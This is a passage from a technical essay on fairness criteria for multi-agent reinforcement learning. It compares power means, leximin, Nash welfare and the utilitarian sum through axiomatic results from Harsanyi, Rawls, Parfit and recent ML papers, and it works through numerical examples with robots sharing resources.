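Separability matters most, because it makes the exchange rate between two agents' returns independent of what the others get. We can therefore use one agent's gain to measure another's returns. Under the Nash product, a fall in agent 2's return from 2 to 1, from 4 to 2 or from 8 to 4 exactly cancels a rise in agent 1's return from 1 to 2. The returns 1, 2, 4 and 8 must therefore be equally spaced on the scale of g, which makes g a logarithm. Under the square-root rule, the equally spaced returns are 1, 2, 3.34 and 5.03. Continuity ensures that a loss of exactly the right size exists, and separability ensures that the spacing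 stays the same whatever agent 3 gets. In the Gini example, the third agent's return changed the exchange rate between the other two, so no fixed g could represent the rule.

The Debreu–Gorman theorem adds the common form of scale invariance. If returns are equally spaced on the scale of g, they must stay equally spaced when all of them are multiplied by 10. Heidari and colleagues explain that only one family of functions meets this condition: g(U) = Uᵖ for positive p, ln U for p = 0, and −Uᵖ for negative p. An exponential function such as g(U) = −e^(−U) does not meet it. It ranks (2, 2) above (1, 4), but if the unit is ten times as large, the same returns become (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), and it ranks the second list higher.

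The transfer principle then requires p to be at most 1. With p = 1 the rule is the sum, which transfers leave unchanged, and with p above 1 a transfer from the worse off to the better off would increase the total the rule assigns.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adds two conditions that affect the welfare score but not the ranking. Doubling all returns must double welfare, and if every return is 1, welfare must be 1. The step that matters here is undoing g after averaging, which puts the score back into the units of the returns. The result is the power mean:

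Mₚ(U) = ((U₁ᵖ + … + Uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 0 this becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For the three joint policies from the first section, the exponent determines the choice, as the curvature of g did there:

| Exponent p | A = (12, 9, 1) | B = (7, 7, 4) | C = (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 7.33 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/2 | 6.19 | 5.91 | 5.00 |
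| 0 (geometric mean) | 4.76 | 5.81 | 5.00 |
| −5 | 1.25 | 4.87 | 5.00 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

As p approaches negative infinity, the score approaches the lowest return. But for any two given lists, a sufficiently negative p gives the same ranking as leximin, because the second-lowest returns still determine the order when the lowest are tied.

Cousins concludes that power means are "effectively the only reasonable family" of welfare functions. This conclusion depends on accepting separability. One part of the printed theorem derives the additive form from monotonicity, symmetry and continuity alone, but Gini-weighted welfare with positive weights has all three properties and isn't additive. The later parts assume separability, so the derivation of power means still holds.

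Separability lets a designer compare two policies for a few robots without knowing how the rest of the fleet is doing. But someone who cares about relative standing has a reason to reject it. An agent with a return of 4 is the worst off if the third agent gets 20, but not if the third agent gets 0, and its claim is arguably stronger in the first case.

Weymark's axioms for Gini-weighted welfare replace separability with a weaker condition. Suppose two lists of welfare levels put the agents in the same order from worst off to best off. Adding the same amount to each agent's level in both lists must not change which list is better, provided the amounts added also follow that order. A rule that meets this condition can give each rank a fixed weight, but it cannot apply a curved function to the welfare levels.

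Cousins (2023) points out in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* that a stronger condition on transfers leads to maximin. Suppose a transfer to a worse-off agent must be acceptable even if almost all of it is lost on the way. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains only 0.001, a Gini-weighted score falls unless the giver's weight is at most a thousandth of the receiver's. Since the fraction that arrives can be as small as we like, every weight except the one on the lowest return must be zero. The condition as printed is too strong for maximin because it requires such transfers to raise welfare, and a transfer that doesn't involve the worst-off agent leaves the maximin score unchanged.

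Power means also require nonnegative returns, which excludes many learning tasks with penalties. If all the rewards are penalties, such as waiting times, the designer can instead minimize a power mean of the losses, which Cousins calls "malfare". Cousins shows that fairness then requires exponents of at least 1. With p = 2, waits of (1, 7) give a malfare of 5 and waits of (4, 4.5) give about 4.26, so the second list is better although its total is higher. Minimizing malfare generally isn't equivalent to converting the losses to utilities and maximizing their power mean, except for the sum and the worst case.

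### How Hammond equity leads to leximin

Leximin isn't continuous, so the Debreu–Gorman theorem doesn't apply to it. Its best-known derivation comes from Hammond, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) present a version that assumes anonymity, strong Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a strict form of Hammond equity. Independence means that the ranking of two joint policies depends only on the returns under those two. Together with strong Pareto, it implies that the ranking depends only on the two lists of returns, not on what the policies are called. Welfare functions, as defined here, always have this property.

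Hammond equity is stated for two agents, but applying it repeatedly lets a gain to the worst-off agent outweigh losses to all the others, provided they remain better off. To compare (1, 10, 10) with (2, 3, 3), we first raise the first agent's return from 1 to 1.5 and lower the second's from 10 to 3. Hammond equity ranks the result, (1.5, 3, 10), at least as high as the original. We then raise the first agent's return to 2 and lower the third's to 3. The axiom applies again, so (2, 3, 3) ranks at least as high as (1, 10, 10). With a thousand better-off agents, we could divide the first agent's gain of 1 into a thousand smaller gains and lower one agent's return at each step.

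Anonymity lets us sort both lists before comparing them, so the same argument applies at the first rank where the sorted lists differ. Strong Pareto makes the ranking strict. For example, (2, 3) ranks above (1.5, 2.5) by strong Pareto, and (1.5, 2.5) ranks at least as high as (1, 100) by Hammond equity, so (2, 3) ranks strictly above (1, 100).

The derivation doesn't assume anything about which comparisons between agents are meaningful, but the route to leximin mentioned in the previous section does. It assumes that the designer can compare agents' levels of return but not their gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers combine this with separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and independence. When two agents disagree about two joint policies and one agent is worse off than the other under both, the designer can't compare the size of one agent's gain with the size of the other's loss. The rule must then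 always favor the worse-off agent or always favor the better-off one. Always favoring the better-off agent produces "leximax", which compares the highest returns first, so ruling out leximax leaves leximin.

The second derivation has little force for a designer who can compare gains. The first has force only if the designer would take 97 units from one agent to give one unit to another. d'Aspremont and Gevers call that kind of equity "extremist". A designer who would not make that trade can still accept the transfer principle, which never requires a loss in total return.

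Leximin is also awkward to use as a training objective. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) reports that no numerical function over all lists of returns reproduces its ranking. Gini weights of 1, α, α² and so on give a ranking that approaches leximin as α approaches zero. For any finite set of joint policies, the two rankings are identical once α is small enough.

### Differences lead to the sum, ratios to the product

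The Debreu–Gorman theorem leaves the exponent p open. A designer can settle it by deciding which features of two lists may affect their ranking.

Suppose a rule compares two lists using only the difference between each agent's returns in them. Moving from (5, 1) to (3, 3) takes two units from agent 1 and gives two to agent 2, as does moving from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Anonymity ties (2, 0) with (0, 2), so (5, 1) and (3, 3) must also tie. Repeating such exchanges shows that any two lists with the same total tie, and strong Pareto then ranks the list with the higher total first. This is the central idea of the theorem for the sum that d'Aspremont and Gevers adapt from the mathematician John Milnor. Their axiom about gains restricts the comparison to differences by requiring that adding a separate constant to each agent's returns leave the ranking unchanged.

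Now suppose only ratios matter. Moving from (8, 1) to (4, 2) halves agent 1's return and doubles agent 2's, just as moving from (2, 1) to (1, 2) does. Anonymity again makes (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie, so (8, 1) and (4, 2) must tie too. Both have a product of 8, and the same argument that led to the sum now leads to the Nash product.

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan prove a theorem of this second kind. In their setting, one policy produces returns for n agents over episodes of H steps, and the welfare function must satisfy four axioms. The first is strong Pareto and the third is anonymity. The fourth is a form of continuity, which requires that if policy π₂ ranks between π₁ and π₃, some mixture of π₁ and π₃ has the same welfare as π₂. Mandal and Gan mix the frequencies with which the policies visit each state and take each action, because mixing the action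 probabilities directly wouldn't mix the returns in proportion.

The second axiom, "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", compares two policies under one set of rewards with two policies under a possibly different set. Writing U′ for returns under the second set, the axiom applies if, for every agent i,

Uᵢ(π₁)/Uᵢ(π₂) = U′ᵢ(π′₁)/U′ᵢ(π′₂).

The ranking of π₁ and π₂ must then match the ranking of π′₁ and π′₂. Mandal and Gan prove that if each state has at least four actions, the only welfare functions satisfying all four axioms are increasing functions of the Nash product. They first compare policies that always take the same action, which lets them turn the welfare function into a ranking of lists of positive numbers. The ratio axiom ensures that this ranking doesn't depend on which actions or rewards they used.

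The ratio axiom is much stronger than ordinary independence, which only prevents other policies from influencing the comparison. The sum satisfies ordinary independence. The ratio axiom also requires the ranking to stay the same when a designer multiplies one agent's rewards by 100, because that leaves every ratio unchanged. It therefore includes scale invariance for each agent separately. Mandal and Gan write that the sum "violates basic axioms", but it violates only this one of their four.

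The paper's counterexample to maximin uses eight-step episodes in which two policies give returns of (4, 4) and (6, 3). Maximin picks the first policy. After agent 2's rewards are multiplied by four, the returns become (4, 16) and (6, 12), and maximin picks the second. The Nash rule picks the second policy both times. The paper counts maximin's switch as a failure. But if the returns are apples, agent 2 really has four times as many, and a rule meant to protect the worst off should switch because agent 1 now has fewer under both policies.

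Designers who can't compare units have a good reason to accept the axiom, and the theorem then gives them a strong case for Nash welfare. Those who can compare units may reject the axiom and with it the theorem's conclusion, though some may still prefer Nash welfare for other reasons.

The proof covers only strictly positive returns. If returns can be zero, the Nash product violates strong Pareto, because (0, 5) and (0, 10) both have a product of 0. Zero returns are common early in training, when some agents haven't yet found a reward. The paper's definition of Gini-weighted welfare also allows weights of zero, but its proof of strong Pareto requires all weights to be positive. With weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, for example, (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 9) tie.

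### What the product guarantees, and what it costs to learn

Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives every agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the maximin policy, provided that some policy gives every agent a positive return. The proof uses the fact that mixing policies also mixes their returns. Let Uᵢ* be agent i's return at the Nash optimum. If a small step toward another policy changes the returns in proportion to Uᵢ − Uᵢ*, the logarithm of the product changes in proportion to the sum of (Uᵢ − Uᵢ*)/Uᵢ*. At the optimum that sum can't be positive, so

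U₁/U₁* + … + Uₙ/Uₙ* ≤ n.

Rewards in this setting aren't negative, so no single ratio can exceed n. The argument holds for any alternative policy, so it proves a stronger result than the theorem. Each agent gets at least 1/n of the highest return it could get under any policy, including one that maximizes only that agent's return.

The 1/n guarantee is substantial for two agents but weak for a hundred, and the bound relative to maximin can't be improved. The paper's example has a single state and two actions. One action gives every agent a small reward δ, and the other gives agent 1 only δⁿ and everyone else 1. With ten agents and δ = 0.01, the maximin policy always takes the first action, and each agent gets 0.01 per step. The Nash welfare policy takes the second action about 90% of the time, so nine agents get about 0.9 each, while agent 1 gets about 0.001, a tenth of its maximin return.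 The example shows how little the guarantee protects a single agent in a large group, though many people would accept that trade.

The paper also studies how quickly an algorithm can learn to maximize each objective in an unknown environment. It measures regret, the total shortfall in welfare compared with the best policy over T episodes. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

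| Objective | Regret of the proposed algorithm is at most | Any algorithm can face regret of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | n·Hⁿ⁺¹·S·√(AT) | n·(H/2)ⁿ·√(SAT) |
| Minimum or Gini-weighted | H²·S·√(AT) | √(HSAT) |

The lower bound for the Nash product grows exponentially with the number of agents, partly because a product of n returns between 0 and H can be as large as Hⁿ. Mandal and Gan say they expected exponential growth for this reason. In the environment they use to prove the bound, the attainable product is itself roughly (H/2)ⁿ, so the bound divided by that product grows only in proportion to n. The table therefore doesn't show that Nash welfare is exponentially harder to learn in any sense that a designer should care about.

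Switching to the geometric mean fixes the problem with units, but Cousins notes that the geometric mean is statistically unstable. If one of two agents gets 100 and the other gets 0, the geometric mean is 0. If an estimate puts the second agent's return at 0.01 instead, the geometric mean rises to 1.

The table also assumes that one learner chooses a single action at each step. If each agent instead has its own A actions, there are Aⁿ joint actions, and the bounds for all three objectives grow exponentially with n.

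### Should it matter which agent is which?

Every derivation above uses anonymity, but few authors defend it at length. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a model of income distribution in which each person has an equal right to the available goods and no one can claim special treatment because of individual characteristics. Anonymity is a natural requirement under that assumption. There are three obvious reasons to doubt that the assumption holds for artificial agents.

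Agents can differ in role. Suppose a scout robot finds apples for two carriers, and only the carriers get a reward for each delivery. The scout's return is low by design, and an inequality-averse rule would sacrifice deliveries to raise it. The better remedy is to correct the measure of how well the scout is doing, or to leave its return out, and then apply anonymity to the resulting set of returns. The case is different if one agent acts for fifty people and another for one. Cousins allows weights for groups of different sizes and revises the symmetry axiom so that each group keeps its weight when the groups are reordered.

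Contribution is harder to account for. A strong robot may do most of the lifting, but anonymity ranks (8, 2) and (2, 8) equally whichever robot did the work. A list of returns doesn't record who did what, so a rule that rewards contribution needs more information. But it is doubtful that a robot deserves more because its designer gave it a higher level. An owner who paid for the better robot has a stronger claim. There may also be a practical reason to reward effort if agents would otherwise learn to leave the lifting to others. That would be a reason to change the training rewards, but it wouldn't show that (8, 2) is a better outcome.

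A designer can often account for past disadvantage without giving up anonymity. Suppose agent 1 got 9 yesterday and agent 2 got 1, and today's options are (9, 1) and (1, 9). An anonymous rule applied only to today's returns ranks the two options equally. Applied to the two-day totals, it compares (18, 2) with (10, 10), and every rule in the table except the sum ranks the second higher if its weights or curvature favor equality. The designer still has to decide what period a return should cover.

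Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2026, argue that a single welfare or inequality score conflates who is treated unequally with how much. They want agents with equal entitlement to get nearly equal outcomes, within a tolerance τ around the mean m. An agent's excess is the part of its deviation that lies outside this band:

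eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − m| − τ·m)

Their measure, Minimum Reallocation of Excess (MRE), is half the sum of the distances between each agent's excess and the average excess. They also report which agents fall outside the band. During training, the algorithm maximizes total return subject to a limit on expected MRE, with a penalty that grows while the limit is exceeded.

The list of agents outside the band does carry information that a welfare score leaves out, but MRE doesn't. Swapping two agents' outcomes leaves MRE unchanged, so it is as anonymous as the scores it is meant to replace. It is also a poor measure of inequality in some simple cases. Two agents always lie equally far from their mean, so MRE is zero for (10, 0) as well as for (5, 5). With no tolerance, the outcomes (0, 0, 4, 4) also have an MRE of zero, because all four agents deviate from the mean by 2. Moving one unit from the third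 agent to the second gives (0, 1, 3, 4) and raises MRE to 1, which contradicts the paper's claim that such transfers never increase it.

The experiments are more useful than the measure. In one, four agents share a server, and each result is an average over 100 runs. Adding the MRE constraint to COMA, a standard multi-agent method, reduced the share of time the server was in use from 0.98 to 0.95. The highest individual utility fell from 0.83 to 0.61, and the lowest rose from 0.00 to 0.03. With another method, WQMIX, the constraint raised use of the server from 0.35 to 0.78 but reduced the lowest utility from 0.06 to 0.03.

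SOTO, a method trained with a Gini-weighted objective, kept the server in use 99% of the time but let one agent take almost all of it. If worse-off agents get larger weights, Gini-weighted welfare is higher when agents split the server's time equally than when one agent monopolizes it. The more likely explanation is therefore that training failed to maximize the objective, though Nguyen and colleagues take results like this as evidence that optimizing one welfare score can leave a few agents with nothing.

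## Maximizing the sum of returns

Most researchers who train agents to cooperate maximize the sum of the agents' returns, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant approach. Often they do so because of a software default they haven't considered. EPyMARL, a widely used code library for multi-agent experiments, adds the agents' separate rewards into one common reward unless the user turns this off. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, the maintainers kept that default to preserve compatibility with earlier experiments. Users can choose the mean instead, but for a fixed number of agents it ranks joint policies the same way.

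### Why the sum is easy to learn

The expected value of a total is the total of the expected values, even if the rewards are correlated. Writing R(t) for the sum of all the agents' rewards at step t,

U₁(π) + … + Uₙ(π) = E[R(0) + γ·R(1) + γ²·R(2) + …].

The right-hand side is the return of a single agent with reward R. A central learner that chooses all the actions therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and it can use the Bellman equation:

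V(s) = max over joint actions a of { R(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }.

Here V(s) is the highest expected total that the agents can still collect from state s, and s′ is the next state. The equation can omit what each agent has already collected, because past rewards add the same constant to every option.

Most other rules need a record of what each agent has received so far. Suppose there is one apple left, worth 3 to agent 1 or 2 to agent 2. Giving it to agent 1 maximizes the sum, whatever happened earlier. If the Nash product applies to the episode's totals, the best choice depends on the history. With totals so far of (1, 4), giving the apple to agent 1 makes the product 16 and giving it to agent 2 makes it 6. With totals of (4, 1), the products are 7 and 12. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that returns are no longer additive under a nonlinear utility function,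 which is incompatible with the Bellman equation. The learner can add the running totals to the state, but this makes the problem much larger.

Maximizing the sum can be much easier than maximizing another welfare function. Fan and colleagues show this with an agent that hands out items one at a time to several users. The agent maximizes the sum by giving each item to whoever values it most, but maximizing the Nash product of the users' totals is NP-hard even to approximate within some constant factor. The difference in difficulty is smaller if the welfare function applies to expected returns and the designer has a complete model of a small environment. For that case, Zhang and Shah use linear programming in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* to maximize the lowest expected return, with a small extra weight on the total.

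When all agents receive the same reward, an agent can't tell whether its own action helped. This is the credit assignment problem, and *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) says that it makes cooperative learning hard to scale to many agents. *CASI* (2026) lists the standard remedies. Difference rewards compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent were absent or replaced. If a team collects 10 apples with its scout and 4 without, the scout's credit is 6, even if its own return is zero. COMA, mentioned in the previous section, compares an agent's action with its alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed. VDN learns the team's value as a sum of one term per agent, and QMIX allows any combination of the terms that increases with each one. Under both, each agent can choose its action by maximizing its own term,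 without a search through all the joint actions.

An additive split can still assign credit incorrectly. Suppose each of two robots can lift, wait or scan. The team gets 6 if both lift, −9 if only one does and 0 otherwise. If training tries all nine combinations equally often, the team's average reward when a given robot lifts is (6 − 9 − 9)/3 = −4, compared with −3 when it waits or scans. The best additive fit to these data therefore makes both robots avoid lifting, although lifting together gives the highest reward. More data from the same nine combinations wouldn't correct the error, because no sum of one term per robot can reproduce these rewards.

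### Harsanyi's theorem

Convenience doesn't show that the sum ranks outcomes well. The best-known argument that it does is the aggregation theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. The derivations in the previous section compared lists of returns, whereas Harsanyi's compares lotteries over outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
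2. The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, the planner ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone.

The third premise is the strong Pareto principle applied to lotteries. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. For two agents, the proof sets each agent's utility at 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Let W(a, b) be the planner's utility when agent 1 gets utility a and agent 2 gets utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1.

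Consider two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. One leads to (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other to (a, 0) or (0, b). Agent 1 has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and agent 2 has an even chance of b or 0 in both, so neither agent cares which lottery the planner picks. By the Pareto premise, the planner must be indifferent as well. Since the planner maximizes expected utility, ½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), and therefore

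W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

Now hold agent 2 at 0. For agent 1, getting a for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that gives it 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Pareto again makes the planner indifferent, so W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). The same argument for agent 2 gives W(0, b) = b·W(0, 1). Writing w₁ and w₂ for W(1, 0) and W(0, 1),

W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

The Pareto condition makes both weights positive. The proof assumes that every combination of individual outcomes is possible, which may not hold in an environment where two robots succeed or fail together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs avoid this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

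Someone who cares about equality is likely to object to the coin-toss step. With a = b = 1, one lottery always leaves the agents equal and the other never does. A planner who prefers the first for that reason has to reject either the Pareto premise for lotteries or the expected-utility axioms for the planner. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that valuing equality for its own sake is a principled reason to reject this kind of Pareto condition. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the condition still leave the planner close to a weighted sum.

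The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the running example, A = (12, 9, 1), B = (7, 7, 4) and C = (5, 5, 5). If the first two agents each have a weight of 1, A ranks first when the third agent's weight is below 2.33, B when it is between 2.33 and 4, and C when it is above 4. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) stresses that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities is meaningful. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a form of anonymity, which requires comparable levels of well-being. Harsanyi also gave a separate argument, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. If returns are the utilities, the observer expects 7.33 under A, 6 under B and 5 under C, so it chooses A.

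### Sen's objection

The utilities in the theorem represent how individuals rank lotteries, whereas utilitarianism is about the sum of well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't connect these utilities to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility function equal to the square root of well-being. The well-being distributions (5, 5) and (10, 0) have the same total, but their utilities add up to 4.47 and 3.16, so Harsanyi's planner prefers the equal distribution and is a prioritarian about well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that the theorem still shows that the planner is averse to inequality in well-being if and only if individuals should be averse to risk in it.

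Greaves replies that Sen's objection is a dispute about words. Before decision theory, "well-being" had no definite numerical scale, so Harsanyi had no independent quantity to confuse with utility. He proposed a scale and then showed that overall good is a sum on that scale.

An agent trained to maximize expected return is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0, so its return is a utility in Harsanyi's sense. But this only describes how the designer trained the agent. Suppose the returns are apples for three households, and each household ranks gambles by the expected logarithm of its apples. Applied to the households with equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem then supports the sum of logarithms, which ranks B above A. Greaves's reply doesn't help a designer who adds up apples, because the theorem supports that sum only if the households are risk-neutral about apples.

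### Free riding, shared tools and side payments

The sum also has practical arguments in its favor. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each agent does better for itself by defecting. If each agent's reward is the total instead, it does better by cooperating, getting 6 rather than 5 when the other agent cooperates and 5 rather than 2 when the other defects. Agents don't need to count each other's returns in full for cooperation to be stable. If each adds a fraction α of the other's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation gives it 3 + 3α, while exploiting a cooperator, who gets 0, gives it 5. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches 2/3.

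Whether maximizing the sum leads to mutual cooperation depends on the payoffs. Xu and colleagues define a social dilemma partly by the condition that mutual cooperation has a higher total payoff than one agent exploiting the other. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, exploitation would total 7 and mutual cooperation 6, so maximizing the sum would leave one agent with nothing.

The case for the sum is strongest when the agents are parts of one tool. A company that owns three apple-picking robots has no reason to prefer 15 apples picked in equal shares to 22 picked in unequal ones. Zhang and Shah agree that the sum is the right criterion for a system whose performance is additive. The designer still has to choose the right quantity to sum. Zhang and Shah mention assembly lines, where throughput depends on how resources are divided among the stations. If every product must pass through three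 stations that can handle 12, 9 and 1 units an hour, the line finishes one unit an hour. With capacities of 5, 5 and 5, it finishes five. The owner should maximize the lowest capacity because doing so maximizes total output.

When the agents have different owners, side payments may separate the question of how much to produce from that of who gets it. Under A, agent 3 can receive 4 from agent 1 and 1 from agent 2, which turns (12, 9, 1) into (8, 8, 6) and leaves every agent better off than under B or C. If returns can move between agents without loss, some division of the largest total always Pareto-dominates any outcome with a smaller total. Even with losses, A with payments can match or beat B for everyone in this example as long as at least 43% of each payment arrives.

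But agents 1 and 2 have to actually compensate agent 3. If they could but don't, agent 3's return is still 1. Money, apples and computing time can be transferred, but a shorter wait or a safer route usually can't. Moving reward points between programs doesn't help if the people they act for receive nothing. Where payments are impossible or unenforceable, choosing A also means accepting how it distributes returns.

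### Who bears the losses

If we compare outcomes by the sum of agents' returns, (12, 9, 1) and (22, 0, 0) are equally good, and (10, 0) is better than (4, 4), an example from Fan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues object that a strict utilitarian might require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

John Rawls argued that this reasoning treats a group as if it were one person. Someone who has a painful operation for better health later gets the benefit that justifies the pain. But when a designer replaces C with A, agent 3 loses 4 and other agents gain 11. A defender of the sum can fairly reply that it counts agent 3's loss in full and that the gains are larger. The disagreement is over whether a large enough gain to some can justify a loss to another who gets nothing in return. The objection is weak for three robots with one owner,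 because the owner bears the loss and receives the gain. It is much stronger if each robot works for a different person.

Repetition makes the problem worse. After 100 days of A, the agents have collected (1200, 900, 100). After 100 days of C, each would have 500. The sum favors A on the last day as strongly as on the first, since past returns add the same constant to every option. This additivity makes the Bellman equation work, but it also means the sum gives no reason to compensate agent 3 for earlier losses. Interchangeable robots could take turns in the worst role and collect 22 each every three days, but the sum ranks that no higher than keeping the same robot there permanently. If one robot is even slightly better suited to the role, the sum favors keeping it there. Training can produce results this lopsided, as it did with COMA in the server experiment.

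Designers can try to help a neglected agent by raising its weight. In the running example, a weight of 3 for the third agent selects B. But sometimes no choice of weights selects the balanced option. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the two weights add up to 1. One weight must be at least 0.5, so one of the unequal options scores at least 5, while (4, 4) always scores 4. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) describes the general limitation that no linear objective can find solutions in a concave region of the Pareto front. This limitation may also explain why, in the delivery example from Fan and colleagues, raising the rewards for neglected places only moved the poor service elsewhere. Tossing a coin between the two unequal options would give each agent 5 on average, but one of them would still get nothing in every episode.

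### When the sum also equalizes

Maximizing the sum of returns sometimes leads to an equal split. Suppose three identical agents share 12 units of computing time, and an agent with x units gets a return of √x. Giving everything to one agent produces a total of 3.46. A split of (9, 3, 0) produces 4.73, and an equal split produces 6, the highest possible. A little more time adds less to the return of an agent that already has more, so moving time from an agent with more to one with less raises the total until their shares are equal. The equal split is best here only because it produces the highest total, since equality itself has no weight in the sum.

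The result requires identical agents, diminishing returns and a resource that can be finely divided. Suppose two agents share 10 units, and x units give agent 1 a return of 2√x and agent 2 a return of √x. The sum is highest when agent 1 has 8 units and agent 2 has 2, with returns of 5.66 and 1.41. Agent 1 is twice as productive with any given amount, but it ends up with four times the return. Equalizing the returns would mean giving agent 2 the 8 units, and the total would fall from 7.07 to 5.66. In more extreme cases, a single agent can receive almost the entire resource.

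Maximizing the sum can also treat identical agents unequally if their returns don't diminish from the first unit they receive. For example, three agents might share 12 units of computing time, with each needing 6 to finish a task that is worth nothing unfinished. The sum is highest when two agents finish their tasks and the third gets nothing, since an equal split would give each agent only 4 units.

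## Maximin, leximin and the leveling-down objection

For the three agents short of computing time, an equal split gives returns of (0, 0, 0), and letting two of them finish gives (1, 1, 0). Choosing the equal split would be leveling down, because it would make two agents worse off without benefiting the third. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, since the lowest return is 0 in both. Some rules that promote equality prefer leveling down, while others never do.

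### Rawls on the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that a larger sum of advantages for many people can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. His difference principle, usually read as a form of maximin, allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Part of his case is that nobody deserves to be born talented or into a rich family, so a society that lets people profit from such luck owes a justification to those who end up with least.

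Rawls also uses a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Unlike Harsanyi, who gave every position an equal chance, Rawls thought that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would judge principles by the worst position they might end up in. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. He offers reasons for the standard that don't depend on the rule, although the thought experiment makes maximin seem like a product of extreme caution. Designers can also confuse the standard with the rule. Training robots to cope with the worst weather they might face means taking a minimum over chance events, not over agents, and it can leave one robot far worse off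 than the rest.

A later argument appeals to reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls came to measure everyone's gains from an equal division of income and wealth. Measuring them from people's present holdings in an unjust society would build in the bargaining power that some people have because of past injustice. Suppose two people start at (5, 5) and can move to (8, 6) or (12, 5.5). The difference principle favors (8, 6), because choosing (12, 5.5) instead would give the first person more by leaving the second with less. But both people would still gain from moving to (12, 5.5), so mutual benefit alone doesn't rule it out. Rawls needs the stronger premise that the better off shouldn't gain by making the worse off poorer, and a utilitarian will ask why a loss of 0.5 should block a gain of 4.

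### From citizens to agents

Little of this carries over automatically to a list of returns. Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to a society's basic institutions, such as property law and taxation, and to people's prospects under them over a whole life. By the least advantaged he meant a large social group. Maximin over returns may depend on a single agent's return in a single task, and that return may be the lowest because of a mechanical fault such as a jammed wheel.

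Rawls also compared people's positions by their primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, rather than by how satisfied they were. People want these goods whatever their aims. Returns are more like satisfaction. Suppose one robot gets a reward only for red apples, which are rare. Its return will be low even if it has more battery charge and time at the trees than the other robots. Maximin over returns would send the whole team looking for red apples. A Rawlsian would compare charge and time, and might conclude that this robot already has more than its share.

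The main obstacle to applying Rawls's case for maximin to robots is reciprocity, rather than the word "person". Rawls lets that word cover nations, business firms and teams in some contexts, with a certain priority for human individuals. If each robot works for a different grower, the growers can look for terms they could all accept, and an equal division of orchard time is a natural starting point. If one grower owns all the robots, nobody is in a position to reciprocate, so the case for maximin must rest on something else. On an assembly line, for example, it rests on the fact that output depends on the slowest station.

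### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit's leveling-down objection applies to caring about equality, which is different from caring about the worst off. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) calls people Telic Egalitarians if they believe that it is in itself bad for some people to be worse off than others. On that view, removing inequality must be in one way an improvement, however it happens. If a natural disaster destroyed everything that the better off have beyond what others have, some people would lose and nobody would gain, yet the Telic view implies that the disaster would be in one way good. It also implies that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even if this didn't help anyone who can't.

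Most Telic Egalitarians also value well-being, so they can agree that blinding people would be terrible on balance. Parfit objects that it would not be good in any way. He distinguishes Strong Egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody, from Moderates, who think the extra benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases. Moderates can still give equality real weight. For example, they might rank a population with everyone at 100 below one with half at 100 and half at 200, but above one with half at 70 and half at 200.

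Parfit also describes the Priority View, which favors the worse off without valuing equality. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. He compares the worse off to people high in the mountains, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. So someone who prefers everyone at 145 to half at 100 and half at 200 may think gains to the worse off count for more, without thinking inequality is bad. Leveling down doesn't benefit the worse off, so on the Priority View nothing about it is good. Parfit thinks his objection to the Telic view has great force, though he doesn't consider it decisive.

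### What an inequality penalty does

A designer who wants more equal returns might subtract a penalty for dispersion from the average:

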